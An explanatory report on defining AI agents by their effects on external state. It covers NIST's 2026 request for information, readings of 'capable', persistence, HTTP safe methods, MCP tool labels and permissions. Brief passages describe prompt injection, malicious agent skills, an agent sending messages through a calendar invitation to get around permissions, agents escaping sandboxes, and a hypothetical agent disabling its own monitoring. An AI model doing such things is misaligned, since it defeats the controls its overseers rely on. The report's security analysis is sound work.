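# Defining AI agents by their effects on external state

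## What is an AI agent, and why does its definition matter?

In everyday usage, an AI agent is software in which an AI model not only answers questions but also takes actions on someone's behalf, such as searching a database, editing a file or buying a ticket. It uses the result of one action to choose the next. The term has spread quickly, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* acknowledges that people use it inconsistently, partly because the line between agents and other AI keeps moving. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, does not define the term.

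Airlines have already run into the problem. In September 2026 Booking.com introduced Lola, an agent that books trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*). Skift's *Mindtrip Launches Sabre’s Agentic Flight Booking With In-Chat Checkout* describes a service that lets customers search for, choose and pay for a flight in one chat. United Airlines then banned AI agents from booking flights for its customers, according to *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026). *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* (Menon, 2026) reports that the ban applies to third-party agents and also covers handling reservations.

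Such a ban would clearly cover a program that finds a fare and pays for it. It is less clear whether it would cover a chatbot that recommends a flight and leaves the buying to the traveller, or a browser that fills in a saved card number when the traveller presses a button. The answers depend on what counts as an agent and what counts as booking. Legislators face the same difficulty whenever they want to require agents to keep logs or get a person's approval before acting.

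### One booking, from prompt to payment

A language model takes text in and gives text out. On its own, it cannot look up a fare or buy a ticket. A system is the product that developers build around one or more models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 30 countries back, classes OpenAI's GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

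An agent also needs scaffolding, the software around the model that gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding of this kind. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides the software into a "harness" that runs the loop and a "scaffold" that supplies the tools. This report uses "scaffolding" for both.

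A complete record of a booking is the easiest way to see how the parts work together. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, includes one. The airline is fictional, with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations in its database, and a second language model plays the customer, Mia Li. The agent uses GPT-4o, which is long out of date, but the mechanism is still current.

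Li writes that she needs a flight from New York to Seattle. This message is the prompt, and the scaffolding passes it to the model with the airline's policies and a list of tools. The model can produce either a message to Li or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The scaffolding, not the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input.

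After asking a few questions about dates and cabin class, the agent makes its first tool call, which returns Li's profile, including two payment cards and two travel certificates worth $100 and $250. A second call searches for direct flights on May 20 and returns departures at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m., but Li doesn't want to leave before eleven. A third call searches for one-stop flights and returns four itineraries through Atlanta, two of them late enough. Li picks the one that leaves at 7 p.m., at $152 for the first leg and $103 for the second, and asks to pay with both certificates. The agent replies that a reservation can take only one, and proposes using the $250 certificate and putting the remaining $5 on a card. It waits for Li to confirm before making the fourth call, which books the seats, records the payment, and adds a new reservation to the database.

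Three of those four calls were read actions, which only obtained information. The fourth was a write action because it changed the airline's records, which had stayed the same throughout a long exchange of messages. Yao and colleagues based their scoring on this distinction. They compare the database at the end of the conversation with the one a correct run would leave, and check that the agent told the customer what she needed to know. The number of searches doesn't affect the score. Six of the thirteen tools in the airline test perform write actions.

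The database is part of the agent's environment, the places where its actions take effect. A booking agent's environment is mostly other companies' computers, while a coding agent's may be a single folder and a robot's may be a warehouse floor.

A second printed session, from *T1-Bench* (2026), starts in almost the same way. A customer asks for a flight from Harrisburg to Portland, the agent runs one search, and the customer settles on a fare of $285.50. When the agent asks for passenger details and a card, the customer decides to think about it and leaves. The agent has taken one read action and no write action, though it was ready to go on to payment. People who define agents by what a system can do will describe this session differently from people who define them by what it has done.

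An ordinary booking website also reads from a database and then writes to it, but it differs from an agent in who or what sets the order of the steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system in which a language model determines the actions, their order and their number during the task, so two runs of the same task can follow different steps. Reid and colleagues instead require a loop in which the system plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. They also point out that chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation have such loops, so the loop alone does not separate the new systems from the old ones.

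In the τ-bench record, a payment is just a line in a database. Real payments are harder because card systems are designed for a person who clicks "buy" on a website they trust. *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, an open technical standard, replaces the click with signed digital records. One sets out the conditions under which the agent may buy while the user is away. Another records the user's approval of particular items at a particular price. A third shows the card network and issuer that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

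Four companies announced a live demonstration of an AI agent buying a plane ticket on November 12, 2026, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). An agent from Booked AI found a real fare through the travel distributor Travelport. The traveller approved the itinerary and price, and Mastercard's system tied that approval to the transaction, so a purchase that differed from it would not have gone through. The agent never saw the card number, which stayed in a vault run by the fourth company, Basis Theory. Travelport and the airline then issued the ticket on their own systems. There was no date for a public launch. The demonstration shows how many parties a single write action can involve, since a person approved the purchase, a model requested it, and three or four companies' software carried it out.

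### Definitions, triggers and bad fits

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) distinguishes a law's scope of application ("this regulation applies to AI") from the legal definition of the term it uses ("AI means..."). Scope includes what the law regulates, whom it binds, where it applies and from when. A definition of "agent" would mostly settle what the law regulates, but it usually also helps settle whom the law binds, because the duties fall on the people who build or run the covered systems.

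A trigger is a condition that makes a particular duty apply to something the law already covers. According to the European Commission, the EU's definition of an "AI system" is broad enough to include agents, and separate conditions then determine which duties apply. Transparency rules have applied since August 2, 2026 to agents that are meant to interact with people or generate content. Heavier requirements, which start in December 2027 and August 2028, apply only to agents that count as high-risk.

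Two agents built the same way can face very different legal obligations. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) maps nine types of agent to the EU rules that each one's actions trigger. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. An agent that answers customers' questions and processes refunds faces transparency and data-protection rules, and becomes high-risk only if it feeds into decisions such as those on credit or insurance. A coding agent triggers the EU's product-security law if its code ends up in products with digital elements. According to the paper, an agent's legal profile depends much more on the field it works in, the external actions it takes, and whose rights those actions affect than on its internal design.

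A system can legally count as an "agent" without that label creating any duties, and duties can apply to it under a different legal term. Quite a few disputes about the definition of agents are probably about which conditions should trigger legal duties.

An umbrella definition is a broad statutory definition that other laws can reuse and narrow. For example, the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 contains a five-part definition of artificial intelligence, which Schuett notes the White House used again in 2020. Reusing a definition saves lawmakers from arguing over terms in each new law. The opposite extreme is a definition written for a single duty.

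Even a rule as narrow as a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign can fit its purpose badly. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, uses the sign to show that a rule can be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. It is over-inclusive because it covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to cover, such as a well-behaved guide dog that does no harm. It is under-inclusive because it misses cases that its purpose plainly reaches, such as bears and pigs. A minimum driving age of sixteen has both faults too, since it bars careful fifteen-year-olds and admits reckless adults. Legislators accept this because age is easier to check than responsibility.

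Both faults depend on a definition's purpose. An umbrella definition has no single purpose, so we can't really judge whether a broad definition of "agent" is too broad until someone attaches a duty to it.

One of the two faults may also be easier for officials to repair. Schauer observes that letting the guide dog in seems a smaller assertion of authority than stretching the sign to cover bears, but warns that this rests on a view about which official mistakes are worse. If that view is right, it is some reason to draft broadly and make exceptions. That reason is weaker when companies must pay for compliance long before any official considers the exceptions.

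Vagueness is a separate defect, because a definition can suit its purpose well on the whole and still leave some cases uncertain. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule against vehicles in a park. As Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Hart took such rules to have a core of clear cases and a surrounding "penumbra" of uncertain ones. A car is in the core, but it is less clear whether roller skates count as vehicles.

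### Three families of definition, and a rule of another kind

Under an effects-based definition, a system is an agent if it can change, or does change, external state. External state is the condition of something outside the system, such as a database, an account or a contract. NIST similarly limited its request for comments to agent systems whose actions can make persistent changes outside the system.

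Under a goal-based definition, a system is an agent if it pursues objectives, or if treating it as pursuing them best explains what it does. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* includes achieving specific goals in its description of agents.

An autonomy-based definition grades systems by how much they do without human direction or approval. Reid and colleagues describe autonomy as how far an agent can decide on and carry out actions independently, and note that approval checkpoints in the software can control it. The agent that served Mia Li would rank higher on this scale if it had paid without asking her.

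Real texts often mix the three. For example, Nannini and colleagues list five characteristics of agents, including breaking a goal into sub-tasks, carrying out intermediate steps without approval for each, and modifying external state.

A capability-based rule applies to a model because of what it can do, regardless of what it is connected to, so it does not define agents. The AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it uses training computation above 10^25 operations as a stand-in for capability. The company that provides the model may not be the one that provides the agent. The separation between capability and agency is not complete, because the European Commission can also designate models individually, and a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it does.

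### Six test systems

Definitions are easier to compare on fixed cases. These six run from a household device to a buyer of airline tickets.

- A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting that someone has chosen, and switches the heating on or off. It repeats this for as long as it has power.
- A scheduled script runs every night at the same hour. It lists the files in a folder, deletes those older than thirty days and stops. It contains no AI model, and nobody confirms the deletions.
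- A chatbot that answers from retrieved documents takes a question, searches a collection such as a company's manuals, and hands the best-matching passages to a language model, which writes an answer from them. The technique is known as retrieval-augmented generation.
- A code-suggestion tool works inside a programmer's editor. It reads the code around the cursor and proposes the next few lines, which the programmer accepts, edits or ignores.
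- A coding agent with command-line access takes a description of a task, such as a bug to fix. It reads the project's files, writes code, runs tests, reads the errors and tries again, and it can save its work to the team's shared code store. The command line lets it run almost any program that its user account may run.
- A travel-booking agent works as in Li's session. It reads the traveller's profile, searches live fares and proposes an itinerary. Once the traveller has approved the flights and the price, it makes the reservation and pays.

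## What does it mean to define agents by their effects on external state?

Of the six test systems, the thermostat, the script, the coding agent and the booking agent change something besides their own output. The retrieval chatbot and the code-suggestion tool only give text to a person. An effects-based definition draws a line somewhere between these two groups, and its exact position depends on a few words in the definition.

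One version of those words appears in a January 2026 request for information from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office within NIST that works with AI companies on testing and research. CAISI used the request to ask the public for comments and evidence on the security of AI agents.

### The request, clause by clause

In the background section of the notice, NIST writes that agents can plan and take autonomous actions that "impact real-world systems or environments". It then describes them by their components, a generative model plus scaffolding, and adds that the tools let the model take "a range of discretionary actions".

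The adjectives "generative" and "discretionary" both narrow the definition. "Generative" leaves out a fraud detector that scores card payments and blocks the suspicious ones, even though blocking a payment affects someone. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a web page about planned security guidance, puts this general kind of scoring in a separate category, predictive AI. NIST does not define "discretionary", but the word naturally means that the system chooses among possible actions rather than following a fixed order, which is close to the test in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*.

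NIST adds that a system may contain several sub-agents, with software that coordinates them, and that companies can deploy agents with little or no human oversight. Low oversight is a way companies may use agents, not a requirement, so a booking system that asks before paying can still be an agent.

After a broader background description, NIST asks people to write only about agent systems "capable of taking actions that affect external state", and defines such effects as "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". A web search is a discretionary action under the background description, but it would not normally cause such a change.

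In the next sentence, NIST excludes three topics unless they bear directly on the security of agents: general information on the security of generative AI, practices for chatbots and retrieval systems "not orchestrated to act autonomously", and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. The last exclusion limits the topic but has no bearing on what an agent is.

That exclusion uses autonomy as its test, while the sentence before it uses effects, and the two tests can give different results. A research assistant might run forty searches on its own initiative and write up the results, but have no tool that can alter anything. It acts autonomously, so the exclusion does not cover it, but it makes no persistent change, so it isn't in scope either. A customer-service chatbot that files a complaint in a database whenever the customer presses a button makes a persistent change but does not act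 autonomously, and NIST gives no rule for either system.

It probably didn't need one, because the scope sentence limits a consultation and has no legal force. NIST also encouraged people to send relevant information beyond its listed topics. According to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, the answers would inform voluntary guidelines and the center's own research.

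The trade news site MeriTalk also presented the sentence as a limit on what comments should address. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates private standards work in the United States, left out the effects test. Its *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) described agents as perceiving their environment, making decisions and acting to achieve specific goals without constant human intervention.

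The wording could still matter. Wallsten and Lam (2026) reviewed the more than 80 substantive comments that NIST received and argue in *Securing AI Agent Systems* that voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in practice. They expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable diligence, and government buyers and insurers to adopt it too. A phrase from a consultation would have this effect only if NIST kept it in such a standard.

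### Three readings of "capable of"

The word "capable" could be read in three ways. On the model reading, it refers to what the model could do if given the right tools. On the access reading, it refers to what the whole system can do with its current tools and permissions. On the record reading, which a cautious lawyer might prefer, a system has shown itself capable only once it has changed something.

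Four days of using one coding agent show how they differ. On Monday an engineer installs it with no network connection and an account that can read the team's files but not save anything. She asks why a test is failing, and the agent reads the code and explains. On Tuesday she lets the account save to the shared code store and adds a credential for releasing software to customers. She asks another question, and again the agent only reads. On Wednesday she asks for a fix, and the agent edits two files and saves them. On Thursday she withdraws the new permissions.

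| Is it capable of persistent outside changes? | Model reading | Access reading | Record reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: read-only account | Yes | No | No |
| Tuesday: can save and release, has only read | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wednesday: has saved a fix | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thursday: permissions withdrawn | Yes | No | Yes |

The model is the same on all four days, so on the model reading the answer is "yes" every day. The answer would also be "yes" for a plain chatbot built on the same model, and NIST's decision to set chatbots aside would then make no sense.

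The record reading does not fit the word "capable" well, and it comes too late for a security agency, which needs to protect the release credential on Tuesday, before anything has gone wrong. In the T1-Bench case where the customer left before paying, the system could have taken the payment, whatever its record showed for that session.

The access reading fits the text best. NIST applies "capable" to systems, not models, and one of its questions lists model capability, scaffolding and tool use as separate factors that might change the risks. Listing them separately would be odd if a system's abilities were simply those of its model.

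Under this definition, a system can become an agent, or stop being one, when a customer connects or removes a tool, even if the developer changes nothing. The customer may not realize how much difference a new tool makes. As an example of the danger, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told NIST that the security firm Koi.ai had found 824 malicious "skills" on ClawHub, an open marketplace for add-ons that extend what an agent can do (FDD, 2026).

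Under the access reading, model capability mostly doesn't affect whether a system counts as an agent. The model needs only enough skill to produce a valid tool call. Tuesday's system would qualify even with a mediocre model, since a mediocre model can delete a file.

Above that minimum, capability matters again, because permissions alone don't determine what a system can do. In its comment to NIST, the AI developer Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that has access to calendars but not email, and discovers that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. A less inventive model with the same permission might never have found this way to send messages.

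The same problem is harder when a system can break out of its restrictions. In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which advises companies to design controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. If Monday's read-only account has such a flaw, a system with a strong model could get past the restriction and alter the code store, while one with a weak model could not, even though the engineer gave both the same permissions.

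"Access" has to mean either the permissions that someone granted or everything the system could reach in practice. Granted permissions are easy to look up, but they leave out cases where the system escapes its restrictions. The second meaning covers those cases, but applying it requires testing how capable the model is. A drafter who wants to keep capability out of the definition should probably use granted permissions and deal with escapes in a separate rule.

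### What lies "outside", and what counts as "persistent"?

NIST's list of components is a starting point for defining "outside". The model, the scaffolding, any sub-agents and the software that coordinates them are part of the system, and everything else is outside it. NIST sets no minimum time for "persistent", but a workable rule is that a change persists if it remains after the agent's action or session ends. Both words are hard to apply in several ordinary cases.

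**The agent's own memory file.** Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or a method that worked. Memory is part of the scaffolding, so an agent that can write only to its own memory file changes nothing outside itself. Anthropic's comment shows why a security specialist might object. An agent can save a mistaken inference, or a false statement that an attacker planted in a document, and act on it long after the source has gone. The best reply is that the note causes harm when the agent acts on it, and if the agent has tools that can cause harm outside itself, those tools already bring it within the definition. The answer changes if the file is in a shared folder where colleagues or other programs read it, so whether anyone else relies on the file seems a better test than which program created it.

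When an agent fetches a web page, the server usually records the request in a log outside the agent, where the record may last for months. Under a literal reading of NIST's definition, every web search therefore makes a persistent outside change, and a retrieval chatbot becomes an agent as soon as it searches the web. NIST can't have meant this. The sensible fix is to count only the changes that a request is meant to bring about, and to ignore by-products that the server's owner creates for its own purposes. A search that adds two cents to the user's bill is still an awkward case, because the user has to pay the charge even though the search wasn't meant to create it. Logs also matter if an agent puts confidential data in the request, which is a form of disclosure and belongs with the problems of systems that only read.

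Developers often let a coding agent work in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a computer that they delete afterwards. The sandbox is part of the agent's environment, so it is arguably outside the agent. But because nothing in it persists, even wiping its whole disk doesn't count as an effect on external state, provided the sandbox stays sealed and nobody copies the agent's work out. Whether it stays sealed depends on how it is built. Wallsten and Lam report that Cognition AI, the company behind the coding agent Devin, urged NIST to prefer virtual machines to containers, a lighter kind of sandbox. Containers share the core of the host's operating system, so a fault there could let an agent's changes spread to the host.

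Whether a message to another agent counts as an external effect depends on where one system ends. If a coordinating program passes a message between two sub-agents, the message stays inside the system. The same text would go outside if a traveller's booking agent sent it to an airline's sales agent. NIST lists other agent systems among the "counterparties" with which an agent may interact. Companies could exploit this distinction by calling a large collection of agents a single system, so that messages among them never count as external. It would be safer to treat agents as separate systems when different organisations run them or when they hold separate permissions.

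Suppose the booking agent places a free 24-hour hold on a seat. Nobody else can buy the seat for a day, and then the hold lapses. The hold is persistent under the working rule because it outlasts the session, even though the seat becomes available again. "Persistent" cannot mean "irreversible", because NIST also asks commenters how well companies can undo, roll back or negate an agent's unwanted actions, and that question would make no sense if only irreversible changes were in scope.

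How long a change lasts may be the wrong thing to measure in some cases. An agent that opens a valve at a chemical plant for one minute and then closes it has restored the valve to its earlier state, but the spilled chemicals remain. The persistence test has to apply to the consequences as well as to the setting the agent changed.

NIST doesn't seem to count changing a user's mind as an effect on external state. Read literally, the definition would include it, because a user is outside the software and a new opinion can last for years. Every persuasive chatbot would then qualify as an agent. But NIST excludes ordinary chatbots, and its list of counterparties includes humans "who are not using the AI agent system directly". This suggests that an email to a stranger is an action on the outside world, while an answer to the user is output. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a post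 about tool use, makes a similar distinction when it describes tools as a way for models to take actions beyond simple text output. The distinction is a convention for sorting systems and doesn't imply that advice is harmless.

### Why a security agency would choose this line

The same attack has different results against a chatbot and an agent. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. According to Anthropic's comment, a manipulated chatbot gives a bad answer, while a manipulated agent takes a bad action. The consulting firm BCG told NIST, in Wallsten and Lam's paraphrase, that the security question moves from what a model can generate to what a system is permitted to execute. CAISI had announced a similar interest in the risks of combining a model's outputs with the functions of other software.

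Security staff already manage access. Under the principle of "least privilege", they give each program only the permissions its task requires, so they need to know which accounts can write to which systems. They can look up whether an account may alter the customer database, but they have no comparable list for whether a system "pursues goals". Checking what a particular action actually changed is harder than looking up permissions.

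A less obvious advantage is that an effects-based test covers agents that do damage without breaking any rule. Anthropic gives the case of a user who asks an agent to delete last month's emails and those from a certain person. The user wanted to delete only the messages that met both conditions, but the agent deleted every message that met either. NIST's guidance on cybersecurity incidents, following federal law, covers occurrences "without lawful authority", and Anthropic points out that this agent arguably had authority because the user had granted it. Wallsten and Lam note that Microsoft also found the existing incident definitions a poor fit for an authorised agent that causes harm. An effects-based test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on whether anyone authorised the action.

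Finally, persistent changes are the ones that somebody may have to clean up. Docusign, which sells software for signing contracts, raised the possibility of a $1 million renewal going through without a checkpoint. The agent's session might last a minute, but the contract would still bind the company after the session ended.

The effects test doesn't measure how dangerous an agent is. It puts an agent that can add events to one person's calendar in the same category as one that can shut down a hospital's network. Anthropic makes the related point that a coding assistant confined to a sandbox needs less protection than one that can write to live systems, and that the right amount depends on what the agent can reach. A security agency can use the test to decide which systems to ask about, but a company can't use it to decide how much to spend on protecting each one.

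### Two objections: simple scripts and leaked secrets

The nightly script from the six test systems deletes files, which is a persistent change outside the script. If the ability to cause such changes were enough to make something an agent, the script would be an agent, and so would much of the software that businesses have run for decades.

NIST's notice excludes the script only because its scope sentence applies to "AI agent systems", which the background describes as including a generative model. A legislator who copied only the phrase about persistent changes would include the script again. Commenters also included a model in their definitions. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, described an agent as a system that uses one or more models to take actions towards a goal.

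Requiring a model does not settle every case. Suppose someone adds a line to the script so that a language model writes a summary of the deleted files, which the script emails to the team. The system now contains a generative model and makes persistent changes, but the model doesn't choose any of the actions. Only the word "discretionary" excludes this script, and a definition that relies on discretion depends partly on autonomy, as the autonomy-based definitions do. A month later, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which proposes a project on how agents should prove who they are, still asked the public how AI agents differ from other software agents.

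Whether a definition of agents should exclude scripts depends on its purpose. A file is equally lost whether a script or an agent deleted it, so a rule about backups should cover both. Requiring a model would make such a rule under-inclusive in Schauer's sense. The requirement fits NIST's purpose well. NIST left scripts out because its notice sets aside the weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty login systems, and concentrates on the new risks that come from having a model inside.

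The objection about secrets is more serious, because much of what people fear from agents is disclosure, and reading a document doesn't alter it. In another of Anthropic's cases, a company bars its agent from the personnel system, but the agent works out employees' salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. The agent had permission to read every file it used and changed no records, but somebody may now know what a colleague earns.

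The definition determines which systems are in scope, but it doesn't limit which of their risks are. If a system qualifies because it can change external state, all its risks are in scope, including leaks. NIST lists threats to confidentiality among the risks it asks about. For example, if an agent can edit files, the risk that it will reveal salaries is also covered.

Another reply is that a secret usually does damage only after the agent sends it somewhere, and sending an email or uploading a file is a write action. This reply doesn't cover cases where the user is the person who shouldn't know the salaries, because an ordinary answer in the chat window would reveal them.

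NIST's scope sentence excludes a system that can read widely but can't write anywhere, and neither reply brings it back into scope. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether such a system should count as an agent or whether a rule about confidential data should cover it instead.

### What NIST has published since, and whether the wording survived

NIST's later documents use "SI agent" for what NIST called an AI agent in January. The new label doesn't indicate how intelligent the agent is. The change comes from an executive order of September 29, 2026, which directs federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", as NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains. Older documents keep their wording. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

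NIST's usage varied from the start. Its *COSAiS Use Cases* page, last updated on the day the request for information appeared in January, describes agents by their autonomous decision-making, limited human supervision and complex goals, without mentioning external state. The page is part of a project to write "overlays", selections from NIST's catalogue of security controls adapted to one kind of system. In October 2026 the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents were still listed as proposed work. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February while the comment period was open, refers only to "agents capable of autonomous actions".

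The first direct result after the comments closed in March was *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that worries about security hold back their adoption, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting.

In May more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on incidents. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the resulting report covers unintended actions and malfunctions as well as attacks. It lists as future work an update of NIST's incident-response guidelines, which Anthropic had criticised for assuming an outside attacker.

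NIST's page for its identity project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, again refers to autonomous decision-making, limited supervision and complex goals. The second in a series of blog posts on the same subject, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), appeared in October. On November 9 NIST released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a classification of attacks and defences with a glossary. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems, and is taking comments until December 18.

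The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA has the closest successor to the January wording. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies define SI agents as systems that take in information from their surroundings and act on their own "in service of a specified goal". They repeat the January list of components (the generative model, the scaffolding, the discretionary actions and the possible sub-agents) almost word for word, but add "typically", so a system without a generative model might now qualify. The new definition replaces the test of persistent outside changes with a goal.

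The subject of the guidance probably explains the change. Agents in training often work in sealed environments, and the agencies worry about agents escaping their controls there. They define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, and which "may or may not affect an external party". For example, an agent might switch off the monitoring inside its own test environment an hour before the developers delete the whole environment. It may have changed nothing that counts under the January test, but it has caused an incident under the October definition.

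The October guidance still considers effects. The agencies write that an incident's severity can depend on how far it affected internal or external systems, and their examples include unauthorised payments, unauthorised contact with outsiders and the movement of machinery. In January, NIST had instead used outside effects to decide which systems to ask about.

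## How can anyone tell whether an action changes the outside world?

Rules that define agents or grade incidents by their effects only work if someone can tell which actions had an effect. People can judge this by the declared meaning of a request, a label from the tool's author, or the permissions the agent holds. They can also compare the world after the action with a baseline, which is the only one of these methods based on what actually happened.

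The answer also depends on what counts as a change. A hypothetical travel-booking agent makes 40 tool calls for one trip. Of these, 34 read fares, seat maps and the traveller's profile, and three save search results in the agent's own cache, a temporary store that no other program uses. Two more place free seat holds, which lapse a day later because the traveller prefers another flight, and one buys the ticket. All 40 calls pass through an outside server that logs them.

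| What counts as an effect | Number of calls with an effect | Which calls |
|---|---|---|
| Every change, including server logs | 40 | All of them |
| Every change except server logs | 6 | 3 cache writes, 2 holds, 1 purchase |
| As above, but not the agent's own cache | 3 | 2 holds, 1 purchase |
| As above, but not changes that expire | 1 | 1 purchase |

If a person had to approve every effect, the traveller would have to answer 40 requests on the broadest count and one on the narrowest. The working rule from the previous section would give three requests, because it excludes logs and private memory but includes a hold that outlasts the session.

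### The declared meaning of a request

Web developers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Every request to a website names a method, such as GET to fetch a page, POST to submit data or DELETE to remove something. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the web standard also known as RFC 9110, calls a method "safe" if the program making the request neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. GET is safe, while POST and DELETE are not.

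This test depends only on what the client asks for. As Fielding and colleagues point out, most servers log every request, and a GET is still safe even if the log fills the disk and crashes the server. Clicking on an advertisement often charges the advertiser, and that request is safe too. The client didn't ask for either result, so nobody can hold the client accountable for them. Fielding (2002) had already argued on a standards mailing list that if a GET costs somebody money, the implementation is at fault, not the user.

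The web standard therefore supports not counting log entries, which reduces the invented example from 40 effects to six. It is less helpful for a search that adds two cents to the user's own bill, because in the advertising case someone other than the user pays.

The HTTP standard defines GET as a "safe" method, meaning that it should only read data, but a website can still change data in response to a GET request. Some website-editing software deletes a page when anyone fetches an address ending in "page?do=delete". The standard requires site owners to block such actions for GET requests, because search engines and other automated programs fetch every link they find. An agent that treated every GET as harmless could delete pages on a site whose owner had ignored this requirement.

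Masinter (2002) recalled that the working group on the standard had held that the server, not the method, ultimately determined whether a request was safe. One proposal was for servers to report in their responses whether a request had been safe. Masinter added that most uses required this information only after the request. An agent deciding whether to ask for approval, however, needs it before making the request.

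Judging requests by their HTTP method can also overstate their effects. POST counts as unsafe, but a website may use it for a long search that changes nothing. The IETF, which maintains the standard, has drafted a new safe method called QUERY for requests that carry a body of data, and http.dev's *HTTP Methods* now lists it as RFC 10008. Until websites adopt QUERY, a check based on methods will flag some searches as possible changes.

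### Labels on tools

Most agents choose from a list of tools instead of composing web requests themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A developer publishes tools on an "MCP server", a small program that an agent's software can connect to, and can attach labels describing what each tool does. A March post on the blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four yes-or-no labels:

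- The read-only hint indicates that a tool doesn't modify its environment.
- The destructive hint indicates that a tool may destroy something, and not merely add to what is there.
- The idempotent hint indicates that repeating a call with the same inputs is safe. Without it, an agent that loses its connection during a purchase could buy a second ticket by trying again.
- The open-world hint indicates that a tool deals with outside parties, such as websites.

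If a developer leaves the labels blank, the software should assume the riskiest value for all four. Applications mostly use the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. An application might run a read-only tool without asking, but before running a deletion tool, list the files it would remove and wait for approval.

The labels can be false because they come from whoever supplies the tool. A malicious developer can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete the user's files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during its design how an application could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The designers compromised by calling every label a hint and requiring applications to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, warns that applications should "never make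 tool use decisions" based on labels from untrusted servers.

Some false labels are more dangerous than others. Marking a harmless tool as destructive wastes a user's time, while marking a destructive tool as read-only removes a safeguard. It would be reasonable for an application to act on a "destructive" label from any server but rely on a "read-only" label only if the server is trusted.

Practice is looser than the specification. According to the Model Context Protocol post, many servers don't label their tools, applications differ in how strictly they assume the worst, and most trust any server the user has chosen to install. GitHub's read-only mode comes closest to letting users filter tools by label, and about 17% of its users have turned it on.

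Even an accurate label can be too coarse, because it describes a tool and not a particular call. A command-line tool can list the files in a folder or erase them. A careful developer has to mark it as destructive, so users see the same warning before both commands and may stop reading it. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering labels that could change while a tool is running, and labels on a tool's results. The July specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends always keeping a human in the loop but lets developers decide how.

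### Permissions

Permissions are harder to fake because the owner of the database or account sets them, not the supplier of the tool. NIST's post on tool use sorts agent systems by whether they have read-only, constrained write or broad write access, and by whether their environment is trusted. Among systems in untrusted environments, one that researches questions on the open web is read-only, and one that controls a whole computer has broad write access.

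A permission check returns the same result for every call in a session. The invented booking agent could write to the airline's system throughout its 40 calls, so the check can't distinguish the 34 reads from the purchase. It shows only what the agent could have changed. The check is enough to decide whether the system is an agent on the access reading, but not which calls need approval or what to put in an incident report.

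Finding that limit can be difficult because one agent may have several routes to the same data. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser if the user supplies a login, or by running code if the user supplies an access token. An auditor who checked only the Drive tool would miss the other two routes.

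Permissions also depend on how the software that enforces them categorizes actions, and those categories may not match the effects people care about. In Anthropic's example, the agent sent a message by editing a calendar invitation, so it needed permission to edit events rather than to send email.

### Comparison with a baseline

The most direct method is to compare the world before and after the action. The τ-bench test scores agents in a similar way, which works because its airline database is small and nobody else uses it. On a real airline's system, other customers might buy 50 seats while the agent is buying one, and the comparison would find 51 sales without showing which one was the agent's.

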